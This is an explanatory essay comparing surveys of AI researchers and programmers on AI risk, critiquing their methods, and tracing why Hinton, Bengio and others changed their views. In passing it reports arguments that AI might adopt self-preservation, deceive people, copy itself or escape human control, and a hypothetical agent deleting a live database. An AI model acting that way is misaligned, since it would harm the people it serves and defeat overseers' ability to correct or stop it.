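About 77% of these respondents worked in universities or research organisations, and 71% had PhDs. Three quarters said their job mostly involved AI. The sample also included scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it, so it was broader than AI Impacts' sample of authors from leading AI venues.

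The best-known result comes from an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", which 3,718 people answered in their own words. The team tried to sort the answers with software, found the results unhelpful and did it by hand. One researcher read a tenth of the answers and drew up 65 categories. After discussion the team cut these to 51 and assigned each answer to up to three of them. These were the sixteen most common worries:

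| Greatest worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse (incorrect or inappropriate use) | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Effects on jobs | 7.1% |
| Public misunderstanding of AI | 5.4% |
| General effects on society | 5.2% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Privacy | 4.0% |
| Errors and unreliable performance | 4.0% |
| Regulation (too little, too much or badly designed) | 4.0% |
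| Alignment and control (whether AI does what people want) | 4.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.9% |
| Inequality | 3.8% |
| "Black box" systems that nobody can explain | 3.8% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |

About 126 people named existential risk. But no worry was very common, and even malicious use got less than 11%. When each person can give only one answer and the answers are sorted into fifty categories, nearly every share will be small.

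The ranking also depends on how the team divided answers into categories. It put "Rogue AI taking over, human extinction" under existential risk but "Eventual disempowerment of humans" in a separate category, with 1.0% of answers. Permanent disempowerment is an existential risk under the usual definition. "AGI is approaching but we are not ready in terms of safety" went under "safety", with 1.6%. Another 2.0% of answers concerned superintelligent or sentient systems.

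Adding those three categories to existential risk and to alignment and control gives a total of 12%, slightly more than malicious use. The true share of people is probably a little lower, because one answer could count in several categories. A fair comparison also combines other worries in the same way. The team did this for malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use, and found that nearly 25% of answers mentioned at least one of them. The 3% figure therefore understates how many researchers worried most about losing control of advanced AI, but they were a small minority in 2024 on any reasonable grouping.

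Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, says she did most of this sorting over a summer. She acknowledges that it involved subjective judgement and that "the 3% figure doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about control or alignment. She also found that few people who wrote about misuse described a specific case, so someone who wrote only "misuse" might have meant exam cheating or an engineered plague. One answer in the misuse category, about a powerful tool "in the wrong hands", could easily have gone under malicious use.

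The team also found that 87% of researchers thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks or that the two were balanced, while 9% thought the risks were greater. In a 2023 survey of the British public by the Office for National Statistics, the corresponding figures were 57% and 28%. Some of the 87% could still be very worried, because the figure includes people who think the risks are as large as the benefits, and those people may expect enormous benefits.

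About half the respondents (51%) agreed that AGI is inevitable, and 24% disagreed. The team didn't define AGI. The result doesn't contradict the AAAI survey, which found scepticism only about reaching AGI by scaling up current approaches. Respondents who thought AGI inevitable were more likely than those who didn't to worry most about existential risk or alignment (5% against 1%). They were also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible.

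### How one researcher can give both answers

A researcher who writes software that finds tumours in X-rays might tell AI Impacts that there is a 5% chance AI will cause human extinction or something comparably bad. When the UCL team asks what worries her most, she might write "fake news", because she sees fake videos every week and is nearly certain that they will get worse. She might also say that AI's benefits outweigh its risks, because she thinks it will save many patients' lives. She would then count towards the half of researchers who give that outcome at least a 5% chance, the 97% who name another worry, and the 87% who think the benefits are at least as large as the risks.

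If the two samples held the same views, at least 46% of researchers would give extinction or disempowerment a 5% chance or more but name something else as their greatest worry. The figure would still be at least 38% after leaving out everyone whose answer fell into one of the five categories about advanced AI.

In AI Impacts' data, optimists often also gave disaster a substantial probability. Grace and colleagues reported that 48% of respondents who thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Of all respondents, 64% gave some probability to both the best and the worst outcomes.

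A 5% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths, and fake videos are very unlikely to do that much damage. If the X-ray researcher had ranked her worries by expected harm and taken her own 5% literally, she would probably have written "extinction".

A respondent may worry most about problems that already exist or that she can do something about. She may also have been thinking of permanent disempowerment, which need not kill anyone. Distance in time explains less than one might expect, because AI Impacts also got a median of 5% when it asked about the next 100 years, though a century is still a long time to most people.

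Or she may not have thought carefully about her 5%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) suggests that when people in AI labs put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, the number can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a new technology. Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many machine-learning experts know little about the main ideas in AI safety. A researcher who has never thought much about the question may say "5%" to mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out". That would explain why so few people who give that answer treat extinction as their main concern.

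The best way to find out is to ask the same people both questions. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) came close to this in a late 2025 study of 272 AI experts. Over three rounds of the *Delphi method*, the experts answered anonymously, read one another's reasons and could then change their answers. They estimated how likely each of 24 risks was to cause a catastrophe within five years if nobody took further precautions, and chose the three risks that concerned them most.

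The experts gave their highest estimate to "dangerous capabilities", which covers AI systems that can deceive people, design weapons or copy themselves. On average, they put its chance of causing a catastrophe at 21.5%, but only 21.6% of them included it in their top three concerns. Slightly more (22.1%) chose disinformation, which was not among the five most severe risks. The two rankings differed most for overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it, which came eighth as a concern but twentieth in severity.

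This supports the idea that even within a single group, the risks people consider most likely can differ from the ones they prioritize. However, the experts estimated probabilities only for risks they knew well, while all of them chose from the full list of concerns, so the difference partly reflects who answered. The experts' percentages also can't be compared with the 5% from AI Impacts, because Saeri and colleagues counted a loss of $100 billion as a catastrophe.

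### Do the questions presuppose existential risk?

Thomas Dietterich, the former AAAI president who in 2015 had called for research on loss of control, declined an invitation to AI Impacts' 2023 survey after reading the questions. He said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of them came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He objected that some required respondents to assume that machines would eventually outperform people at every task, which not every researcher accepts. He thought almost any result could then be used to support alarming conclusions.

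This is a fair objection to the question about good and bad outcomes, which makes that assumption. It doesn't apply to the questions that asked directly about extinction or disempowerment. Those mention "future AI advances", so a respondent who thinks human-level machines are impossible can answer 0%. Dietterich is right that almost any answer above zero sounds alarming, but it would sound alarming however the question was worded, because extinction is so bad.

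His better reason for questioning the value of the answers was that most respondents probably don't carry out a careful risk analysis, and nobody asks them to justify their numbers. He wanted funding for research that assesses each risk and benefit properly, so his refusal isn't evidence that he had stopped taking the subject seriously.

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He complained that it invited speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen, and that this draws attention away from more urgent problems. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, concedes part of this in AI Impacts' methods FAQ. She writes that it isn't clear which extremely bad outcomes respondents have in mind, and that some mentioned outcomes other than extinction in their comments. She thinks the share who mean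 literal extinction may be low. Headlines that gave a 5% chance of AI "wiping out humanity" therefore overstated the findings.

Grace's main defence is that the result doesn't depend on how one question was worded. Everyone who completed the 2023 survey got two questions about outcomes of this kind, in varying combinations. The median answer was 5% for three of the four wordings and 10% for the other. She also rejects the charge that the survey was mainly about doom, because half the respondents considered everyday dangers such as misinformation and inequality before it mentioned extinction.

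The consistency across the four wordings rules out one badly written question as the cause. But all four mention extinction and ask for a percentage, so if that format raises answers, it would raise them for all four.

Karger and colleagues found in 2023 that a question's format can greatly change the answers. They gave some college graduates examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to write the risk of extinction from AI as "1 in X". Their estimates were almost a million times lower than those of graduates asked in a different format.

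Grace replies that someone who means 0.0001% but feels they should write a whole number would write 0% or 1%. It is hard to see why they would write 5%, and many of the AI researchers gave 10% or more. She adds that more thought should lower answers that come from confusion, but researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or slightly higher numbers. These are good reasons to think that most respondents did not mean one in a million, but weaker reasons to think that they would still answer 5% if asked in a different way. Nobody seems to have asked AI researchers to answer in the "1 in X" format.

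O'Donovan and colleagues complained instead that asking experts for probabilities reveals very little about how diverse or uncertain researchers' opinions are. This is true of a headline that gives only the median, but AI Impacts published the whole range of answers, and they vary enormously.

The UCL question makes its own assumption, that the respondent is worried about something. Only 1.4% rejected it, including one who wrote "Nothing, it's just a software." The question also allows only one worry, so the answers can't distinguish a researcher who thinks extinction is nonsense from one who ranks it a close second.

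### Who stayed away

| | AI Impacts, 2023 | UCL, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| People invited | 18,459 | 99,516 |
| Started answering | 15% | 7.6% |
| Reached the end | 14% | 5.3% |
| Payment | $50 | None |

Most people invited to either survey did not answer. If their views differ from those of the people who did, the results could be badly wrong, even with a large sample.

Grace compares AI Impacts' response rate of 15% with a UCL rate of 4%. This exaggerates the difference a little, because the 15% includes people who answered only some of the questions, while the 4% counts only the responses that the UCL team analysed. The fairest comparison is the share of people who reached the end of each survey, which was still clearly higher for AI Impacts (14%) than for UCL (5.3%). Grace also criticizes the UCL team for choosing its population in a way that outsiders can't check. But the 2026 paper gives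 the subject categories and dates and describes a random selection of authors.

Some evidence suggests that people who fear AI were not much more likely to answer the AI Impacts survey. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. About 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, so few people quit over the questions about extinction. Only about 10% said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and the median risk estimate was the same among people who had hardly thought about those effects.

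In the question on good and bad outcomes, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. If the true share among everyone invited was only 25%, and response bias raised it to 58%, then about 35% of the researchers who held that view must have responded, compared with about 8% of the others. Such a large difference seems unlikely because the invitation did not mention risk.

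Bias could also come from researchers who, like Dietterich, don't take part because they dislike the questions. Grace mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that about a tenth of non-respondents might have had such reasons. If that tenth would all have answered below 5%, and the other non-respondents resembled the respondents, the 58% would fall to about 53% and the median would still be 5%.

Uneven response rates also introduced smaller biases. Women were about two thirds as likely as average to take part, and they expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. People who took their first degree in Asia were also less likely to respond, but they gave higher estimates of extinction or disempowerment, so their low response rate may have made the results slightly less alarming.

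Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation to the AI Impacts survey because she doesn't generally answer emails from strangers. She suspected that the survey attracted junior people with less email and people keen to make their views known. She also pointed out that AI Impacts had left out the main AI ethics conferences, whose authors might well have put discrimination and privacy first. Leaving out these conferences weakens claims about which risks researchers prioritize more than it weakens the 5% figure, because someone who studies discrimination may have any opinion about extinction.

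Critics also point out that AI Impacts has received funding from organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has increasingly focused on existential risk from AI. Grace answers that she could easily find funding for this work without pleasing anyone, and that much of the money goes to respondents in order to reduce bias. She has also written at length against the argument that AI will destroy humanity. Her funders' interests are a reason to read the survey questions carefully, which readers can do because AI Impacts has published them all.

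The UCL researchers conclude that policymakers should work on risks that already concern the public "rather than speculating on future potential risks". This doesn't follow from their data, since the risks that most worry researchers aren't necessarily the ones that most deserve attention. Their survey may also have attracted people with a special interest in AI's effects on society, and the UCL team accepts that some such bias is likely. It's hard to say whether this would raise or lower the 3%.

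### Surveys that asked about benefits and policy

Luye Bao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,352 AI scientists, with a response rate of about 8%, and used a statistical method to group them by similar patterns of answers. According to O'Donovan and colleagues, the largest group, 41% of the scientists, was "ambivalent", seeing both high risks and high benefits. Another 21% were positive and 10% sceptical. Among the public, only 21% were ambivalent and 4% positive.

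The ambivalent scientists Bao and colleagues identified help explain the UCL team's 87%. Many people who see high risks and high benefits would say the two balance, or that the benefits are slightly greater, so the 87% would include them along with colleagues who see hardly any risk. Scientists can therefore be much more enthusiastic than the public without thinking AI is safe. But Bao and colleagues measured risk in general, so their results don't show how many of the ambivalent scientists were thinking of extinction.

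Researchers' optimism about AI is also a poor guide to what they want governments to do. In the Pew Research Center's 2025 survey, the 1,013 AI experts were more optimistic than the American public, but O'Donovan and colleagues report that both groups wanted more regulation. Similarly, two thirds of researchers in the UCL survey wanted the makers of AI systems to be accountable for those systems' effects in the world.

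Answers about slowing AI down depend just as much on what people are asked. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, only 35% of AI Impacts' respondents had said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Opinion may well have shifted in three years of rapid progress, but the difference between the two percentages doesn't measure that shift, because AI Impacts asked about AI progress as a whole and let people choose the current speed, as 27% did.

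A better survey would ask researchers the UCL team's open question before mentioning extinction, then ask the same people for probabilities. Half would answer in percentages and half as "1 in X". The survey could then ask those who gave a high probability but named another worry to explain why. Grace has suggested paying some people much more than $50 to see whether reluctant respondents think differently from willing ones. This would cost more than repeating the existing surveys, but it would show whether the typical 5% is a belief that researchers act on or a number they give when asked.

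## What do working programmers and IT staff think?

Most of the evidence about computing professionals who don't research AI comes from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer website for programmers that has surveyed developers every year since 2011. In 2018 it asked them about the dangers of AI, including machines that surpass human intelligence. Since 2023 its questions about AI have mostly covered whether developers use AI tools, trust them and think AI threatens their jobs. The surveys are therefore much more useful for learning how programmers feel about AI at work than for estimating how many of them fear a catastrophe.

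### What developers found dangerous and exciting in 2018

More than 100,000 developers took the survey that January, according to Stack Overflow's *The 2018 Developer Survey Results are Live* (2018). They chose the most dangerous and the most exciting aspect of AI from the same four options. ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Developer Survey* lists the options, and Dice's *Artificial Intelligence Doesn't Scare Developers* gives most of the percentages. Each figure for fairness is 100% minus the other three percentages.

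| Aspect of AI | Most dangerous | Most exciting |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms making important decisions | about 28% | 23.5% |
| AI surpassing human intelligence ("the singularity") | about 28% | 23.3% |
| Changing definitions of fairness | about 24% | about 12% |
| Increasing automation of jobs | 19.8% | 40.8% |

The second row is weak evidence that over a quarter of programmers feared superintelligence. Each of the four options would have received 25% if everyone had picked at random, and respondents who thought all four harmless could only say so by skipping the question. Stack Overflow concluded only that developers disagreed about what the dangers were.

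Being surpassed by AI is also different from losing control of it. Nearly as many respondents found being surpassed the most exciting prospect as found it the most dangerous. Stack Overflow also invited written comments, and reported that "there was not much serious worry about Skynet", the AI that turns on humanity in the Terminator films. Many developers wrote instead about bias built into algorithms and AI whose reasoning nobody can inspect.

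In a separate question, about 73% of respondents were more excited about AI's possibilities than worried about its dangers, while 19% were more worried and 8% hadn't thought about it much. Computer Weekly's *Coders feel responsible for impact of artificial intelligence on society* reports that data scientists and machine-learning specialists were the most concerned about AI's advance, but ADTmag reports that designers and mobile developers worried most about the singularity. If both are right, the developers who worked most closely with AI were more worried than their colleagues, but mainly about things other than the singularity.

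Stack Overflow also asked who was primarily responsible for considering AI's effects on society. Of those who answered, 47.8% chose the people who create AI, 27.9% a government or other regulatory body, 16.6% prominent industry leaders, and 7.7% nobody. (Computer Weekly reports in its opening sentence that three quarters chose AI's creators, which contradicts its own figures.) The most popular answer fits ACM's code of ethics from the same year, which also puts the duty on professionals.

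Developers who held programmers primarily responsible could still have favoured regulation. Computer Weekly also describes a poll of 500 IT professionals by Topcoder, a network of freelance technologists. In that poll, 80% wanted government involvement in preparing workers for AI, 61% wanted changes to public education and 55% wanted governments to help companies retrain their staff.

### More use, less trust

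When Stack Overflow first asked about AI tools in 2023, 44% of developers used them, according to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026). Use then grew quickly while opinion of the tools worsened:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI tools | 62% | 79% |
| Use them or plan to | 76% | 84% |
| View them favourably | 72% | 60% |
| Trust their accuracy | about 40% | 33% |
| Distrust their accuracy | 31% | 46% |
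| Don't see AI as a threat to their job | 68% | 64% |

Stack Overflow's *2024 developer survey insights for AI/ML* (2024) notes that the favourable share was already lower in 2024 than in 2023. Its *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (2025) reports the rise in distrust. The company has also published figures of 29% and 31% for trust in 2025, but whichever figure is used, more developers distrusted the tools' accuracy than trusted it.

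The main reason seems to be daily irritation. The most common complaint in Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025), from 45% of respondents, was about answers that are "almost right, but not quite". Code that looks right can hide a bug for weeks, so it can waste more time than code that crashes immediately. Two thirds said they were spending more time fixing almost-right code, and 75% said they would still ask another person when they didn't trust the AI's answer.

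Frequent users trusted AI more, however. In the 2025 survey, 49% of daily users trusted it, compared with 30% of weekly users, according to Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted*. People may learn through practice when they can rely on the tools, or those who already trust the tools may use them more.

### What changed in 2026

Stack Overflow changed two important questions in its 2026 survey, which received 30,903 responses. Through 2025 it asked, "Do you currently use AI tools in your development process?" The new question covers AI tools or agents "in your role at work", according to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026), which gives both wordings. A programmer who used a chatbot only to draft work emails could have answered no in 2025 but would count as a user in 2026. Stack Overflow also stopped asking whether respondents were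 developers by profession, so Our World in Data now counts people who write code as a primary part of their job.

A jump in use between the two years could therefore come partly from the wording, but other figures suggest that use did grow. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports that daily use of AI agents at work rose from 14% in the 2025 survey to 37% in a smaller poll in April 2026. Sacha Greif, who runs a separate survey of web developers, reports in *The Most Concerning AI Risk of 2026* (2026) that the share of respondents' code generated by AI rose from 28% to 54% in a year.

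The change to the question about trust matters more. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) announces that over 87% of respondents had some trust in AI's output, "a huge increase from 31% last year". These were the answers:

| How far respondents trust AI's output at work | Share |
|---|---|
| When they can easily verify it | 48.0% |
| For many tasks, but not important decisions | 16.3% |
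| For low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| Not for most tasks | 12.3% |
| For many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or don't use AI | 0.5% |

The 87% combines all the answers that begin "I trust it", including the one about output that is easy to verify. Someone who checks every line because she expects mistakes could truthfully choose that answer, and in 2025 she would probably have said she distrusted the tools. The apparent rise in trust may therefore be mostly an effect of how the question was framed. The share with a favourable view of AI tools rose only from 60% to 62%, which also suggests that opinion did not change dramatically.

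All these percentages describe people who chose to answer, and Stack Overflow recruits them mainly through its own website, blog and email list. AI may be changing who responds. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 64% said they now visited the site less for simple questions. Developers who have left it for a chatbot are unlikely to see the survey, and they probably view AI more favourably than those who remain. The number of responses has fallen by more than two thirds since 2018, and fewer than half of the 2026 respondents answered the question about their attitude to AI tools.

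### Why distrusting code differs from fearing loss of control

Developers' fears about AI in software development "center on losing control", according to JetBrains' *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). JetBrains mentions this together with code quality, security and developers' sense of their own competence. A programmer can feel that she has lost control of her own project without thinking that AI systems will escape human control.

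Suppose a programmer asks an AI assistant to write a program that sorts invoices by date, and the program puts some in the wrong order. She notices during testing and deletes the code. She has good reason to distrust the tool, but she never lost control of it, because she could correct it without resistance.

An AI agent that never made a programming mistake could still pursue a goal its users don't want, and its skill would make it harder to stop. So as AI improves, distrust of its accuracy could disappear while the reasons to fear loss of control grow. Someone who sees AI fail at simple jobs every day may also conclude that it is far too weak to threaten humanity, as one signer of the BCS letter did in 2023. The 46% who distrusted AI's accuracy in 2025 might therefore have been less afraid of extinction than their colleagues, but the published percentages don't show whether they were.

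The two concerns overlap when an AI system can act without approval. An agent with access to a company's live database might delete it by mistake before anyone can intervene, a brief loss of control caused by unreliability. Many developers seem to guard against this. Stack Overflow reports that in 2026, 67% of those who developed with AI used it to write code in areas they knew well and 61% used it for debugging, but only 20% used it to deploy, run or troubleshoot live systems. Developers who keep AI away from live systems because it makes mistakes also make the AI easier to stop, even if they have never thought about superintelligence.

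### From excitement about automation to worry about jobs

In Stack Overflow's 2018 survey, twice as many developers called job automation the most exciting aspect of AI as called it the most dangerous. Those who found it exciting may have been thinking of other people's jobs, or of the dull parts of their own. When Stack Overflow later asked about respondents' own jobs, most still felt safe, although their share fell slightly between 2024 and 2025, to 64%. The other 36% included some who were unsure.

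Technology workers seem more pessimistic in 2026. Among the risks of AI, web developers in Greif's survey that year worried most about job loss. Military use also ranked high, which Greif connects with news at the time about the Pentagon, and many respondents worried about the environment. In a survey of technology workers by Lenny's Newsletter (2026), four in ten worried about losing their job. About half felt that AI had made them more capable, and the other half felt less sure of their value.

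*State of Devs 2026*, a broader survey by Greif's organisation Devographics, ran from July to September 2026 and had 5,463 respondents. About 26% thought it somewhat or very likely that they would have to change careers within five years for reasons beyond their control, and half thought it unlikely. Devographics didn't ask whether AI would be the cause, so some may have been thinking of the economy or their health.

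These surveys had different respondents and questions, so they can't show exactly how much worry about jobs has grown. But they strongly suggest that programmers as a group no longer see automation mainly as something to look forward to.

Developers can also like AI as a tool and dislike what it does to their profession. In the *State of Devs* survey, about half felt positive about AI overall and about 40% felt negative. In Stack Overflow's survey, which asked about AI tools at work, 62% were favourable and 22% unfavourable. Web developers had expressed the same mixed views a year earlier. In *What Web Developers Really Think About AI in 2025* (Greif, 2025), 59% said AI had made them a lot more productive, while 60% thought relying on it would make developers less skilled.

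### The missing trend on existential risk

Stack Overflow does not appear to have repeated its 2018 question about AI surpassing human intelligence in the same form, so its surveys can't show whether programmers have become more worried about existential risk. Its later questions about accuracy and jobs don't measure this, because a developer can expect to lose her job to AI and still dismiss the idea that it could cause human extinction.

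In *State of AI 2025* (2025), a survey that closed in March of that year, Devographics asked web developers to rate their agreement with the statement "AI poses an existential risk to humanity" on a five-point scale. Greif reports that most of the more than 4,000 respondents were neutral, "with a slight bias towards optimism". They were divided on whether AGI, which Devographics described as "real" thinking AI, would arrive within ten years.

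A neutral answer is hard to interpret because it may come from someone who sees good arguments on both sides or from someone who has never considered the matter and wants to finish the survey. Agreement is ambiguous too, since a person who puts the chance of extinction at 5%, the typical figure among AI researchers, could agree because 5% is a serious risk or disagree because extinction probably won't happen. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that web developers overwhelmingly feared extinction or overwhelmingly dismissed it as science fiction.

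The survey's focus on AI probably biases its sample toward developers who already use AI and care about it, according to the introduction to the 2026 edition, which had 7,258 respondents (quoted in beSpacific's *State of Web Dev AI survey*, 2026).

Surveys of people who write code reveal little about network administrators, auditors and help-desk staff. Societies with members in those jobs, such as BCS or ISACA (an association for IT auditors and security specialists), are well placed to poll them. To be comparable with the surveys of AI researchers, a poll would have to ask members how likely they think an AI catastrophe is, because a question about whether they are "concerned about AI" could instead measure worry about data leaks.

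## Which events and arguments changed minds?

Surveys can show that researchers' opinions changed, but rarely why. Alarm at ChatGPT and the models that followed it is the most obvious explanation, though some researchers may have found an argument persuasive, and others may have worried for years and spoken up only when famous colleagues did.

Most of the growth in AI researchers' support for safety research came before OpenAI released ChatGPT, which suggests that ChatGPT wasn't the only cause of the change in views. But researchers expected human-level AI much sooner in the survey after the release than in the one before it. The new systems probably did more to change people's minds about when powerful AI would arrive than about whether its dangers deserved study.

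### From ChatGPT to the extinction statement

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and GPT-4, a much more capable model, on 14 March 2023. Two weeks later, the Future of Life Institute, which was also behind the mild research letter of 2015, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March. It called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs didn't act quickly. Labs and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules.

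The letter asked whether people should let machines "flood our information channels with propaganda and untruth", whether they should automate away fulfilling jobs, and whether they should "risk loss of control of our civilization". People could therefore sign it because they were worried about propaganda, jobs or human survival.

The signatories of the letter included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, Andrew Barto, a founder of reinforcement learning, Stuart Russell, Bart Selman and Moshe Vardi. The list was unreliable at first. Patriquin (2023) reported in *Yoshua Bengio signs open letter calling for a six-month halt* that the names of Bill Gates and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had appeared and then vanished, and that other people denied having signed. The Future of Life Institute eventually counted 31,810 signatures. But six months after the letter, Albergotti (2023)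 found in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact* that companies and consumers had "only accelerated" their adoption of AI.

On 1 May the New York Times reported that Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks had helped make the new systems possible, had left Google. He said he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without having to consider how doing so would affect the company. Later that month, Bengio published an essay on how AI systems might "go rogue".

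The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* followed on 30 May. It was a single sentence stating that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it, according to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn*. Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, pointed out that they included many leading figures who had not signed the pause letter. One was Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who thought a six-month pause would achieve nothing unless the whole world joined in, including China, but could endorse a statement that did not call for one.

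The Center for AI Safety said that experts could find it "difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks, and that it wanted its statement to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took those risks seriously. It evidently believed that many were already worried but kept quiet. If it was right, the statement revealed opinions more than it changed them. This fits Russell and Vincent Conitzer's later explanation, in AAAI's 2025 report, that AI researchers had learned from past embarrassments not to speculate about the future.

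### What Hinton and Bengio gave as their reasons

Hinton told the New York Times he had thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or even further, but no longer did. He had spent decades treating artificial neural networks as a poor imitation of the brain. By the spring of 2023 he suspected that they had become better at learning than the brain.

Geoffrey Hinton told MIT Technology Review why he had changed his mind. He said the human brain has about 100 trillion connections and the largest language models had at most about a trillion, yet GPT-4 knew hundreds of times more than any one person. He also pointed out that identical copies of a digital model can share what they learn. If a thousand people each read a different book, they would have to explain the books to one another in words. A thousand copies of a model could pool the changes that reading made to their connections,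 so that every copy benefits from all thousand books.

Hinton's comparison of connections is a weaker argument than his point about sharing knowledge. GPT-4 was trained on far more text than a person could read in many lifetimes, which could explain its broader knowledge even if its way of learning is worse. The ability to share knowledge is an advantage of digital systems however well each copy learns. Hinton also argued that there are very few examples of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one.

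Bengio argued in his essay that brains are biological machines, so a machine with human-level intelligence is possible. He wrote that a computer that learned as well as a person would soon surpass people, because it has more memory and can exchange information much faster. Such a system might turn against people because somebody told it to, or because it adopted self-preservation as a step towards some other goal. That July, Bengio told the US Senate that human-level AI might arrive within a few years or a couple of decades. He and others had previously thought it was decades or even centuries away.

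Bostrom, Russell and Good had made similar arguments about danger years before. Hinton and Bengio changed their estimates of how soon those arguments would matter. People can misremember why they changed their minds, but the dates fit their accounts, and both men were admitting that they had been wrong.

Researchers also had something to lose by changing their minds. Bengio told the BBC that he felt "lost", and Fortune (2023) reported that the dangers had left him questioning his life's work. He later wrote that researchers find it hard to accept that their work might be dangerous because they naturally want to feel good about it. That may help explain why arguments he had known for years had so little effect on him before 2023.

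### Why LeCun and Ng were not persuaded

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio. LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, did not sign the extinction statement, according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* reported that Meta's leaders did not sign it either. LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador had already argued in Scientific American in 2019 that intelligence does not by itself produce a drive to dominate. They argued that people have this drive because they evolved as social animals.

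LeCun also thought that large language models would not lead to human-level intelligence, because they learn mostly from text, understand little about the physical world and plan badly. He expected engineers to make later systems safe by improving them gradually, as they had done with jet engines, and by giving them objectives that limit what they can do.

His point about domination is a good answer to anyone who assumes a clever machine will be ambitious because clever people often are, but a weaker answer to Bostrom's argument that power helps with almost any goal, whether or not a machine has a drive to dominate. The comparison with jet engines depends on accidents being small enough to learn from. The doubts about language models were mostly about timing, so they could reassure people only until someone found a better method.

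Andrew Ng, who had led AI research at Google and Baidu, said in 2015 that worrying about killer robots was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In 2023 he still couldn't see how AI would cause human extinction, and he argued that large companies were encouraging the fear to win regulations that would burden smaller competitors and developers who share their models freely. His argument is a reason to read the companies' proposals sceptically, but it isn't evidence of how likely extinction is, and it can't explain why university professors signed warnings about it.

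LeCun and Ng saw the same progress as Hinton and Bengio but did not change their views, so GPT-4 alone was not enough to change an expert's mind. Its effect depended on whether the expert thought language models were a step toward general intelligence, and on what they expected an intelligent machine to do.

### Why people signed

For *Why They're Worried* (2023), Struckman and Kupiec of MIT asked early signers of the pause letter for their reasons. They emailed 143 people, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 of the contributors. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause, and a large majority did not expect the apocalyptic scenario described in parts of the letter. One person hadn't read the whole letter. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, thought that both the request and the reasons for it were wrong.

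People signed the letter because they thought companies were releasing poorly understood systems too fast and that the publicity might help. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, hoped it would give companies "some cover" for being cautious. Alan Winfield, a roboticist, wanted regulators to notice. James Koppel, who trains software engineers, was among the few who mainly feared extinction, and he thought even a 1% chance of it was reason enough not to build such systems.

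A few people said they had changed their minds, though not always about extinction. Barto recalled that unexpected behavior from a system was exciting in the early days of reinforcement learning, but "it doesn't seem so cool when it's available to the world". Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, had recently represented one of the biggest automation projects in the world, but had never felt that a technology seriously threatened jobs until AI. Both were reacting to what companies had released.

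These interviews were a student project with a small, self-selected group, and they left out everyone who refused to sign the pause letter. But they are good evidence that signing it did not imply a belief in doom. ACM published a summary of the findings on the Communications of the ACM website.

Other signers gave similar explanations. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, disagreed with people who feared self-improving machines in the near future. He was more worried about widely used "mediocre AI" in the hands of criminals and terrorists, according to NPR's *Tech leaders urge a pause in the out-of-control artificial intelligence race* (2023). Scott Niekum, who runs an AI safety lab at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, signed both the pause letter and the extinction statement. He told Michigan Public (2023) that society had to prepare for problems ranging from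 near-term effects on minorities to long-term catastrophe.

Famous signers also attracted others. The Future of Life Institute approached hundreds of leading researchers and industry figures before it published the pause letter. According to The Logic's *Doom Inc*, a signer named Brena received another email from the institute's president two months later with the subject line "Invitation to join Hinton, Bengio & Amodei". The forum LessWrong has a list of eminent signers titled *Social proof of existential risks from AGI*. Taking a danger more seriously because Hinton does is reasonable, but if many people sign for that reason, a thousand signatures reflect much less independent judgement than they seem to.

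### Vardi, Horvitz and two AAAI presidents

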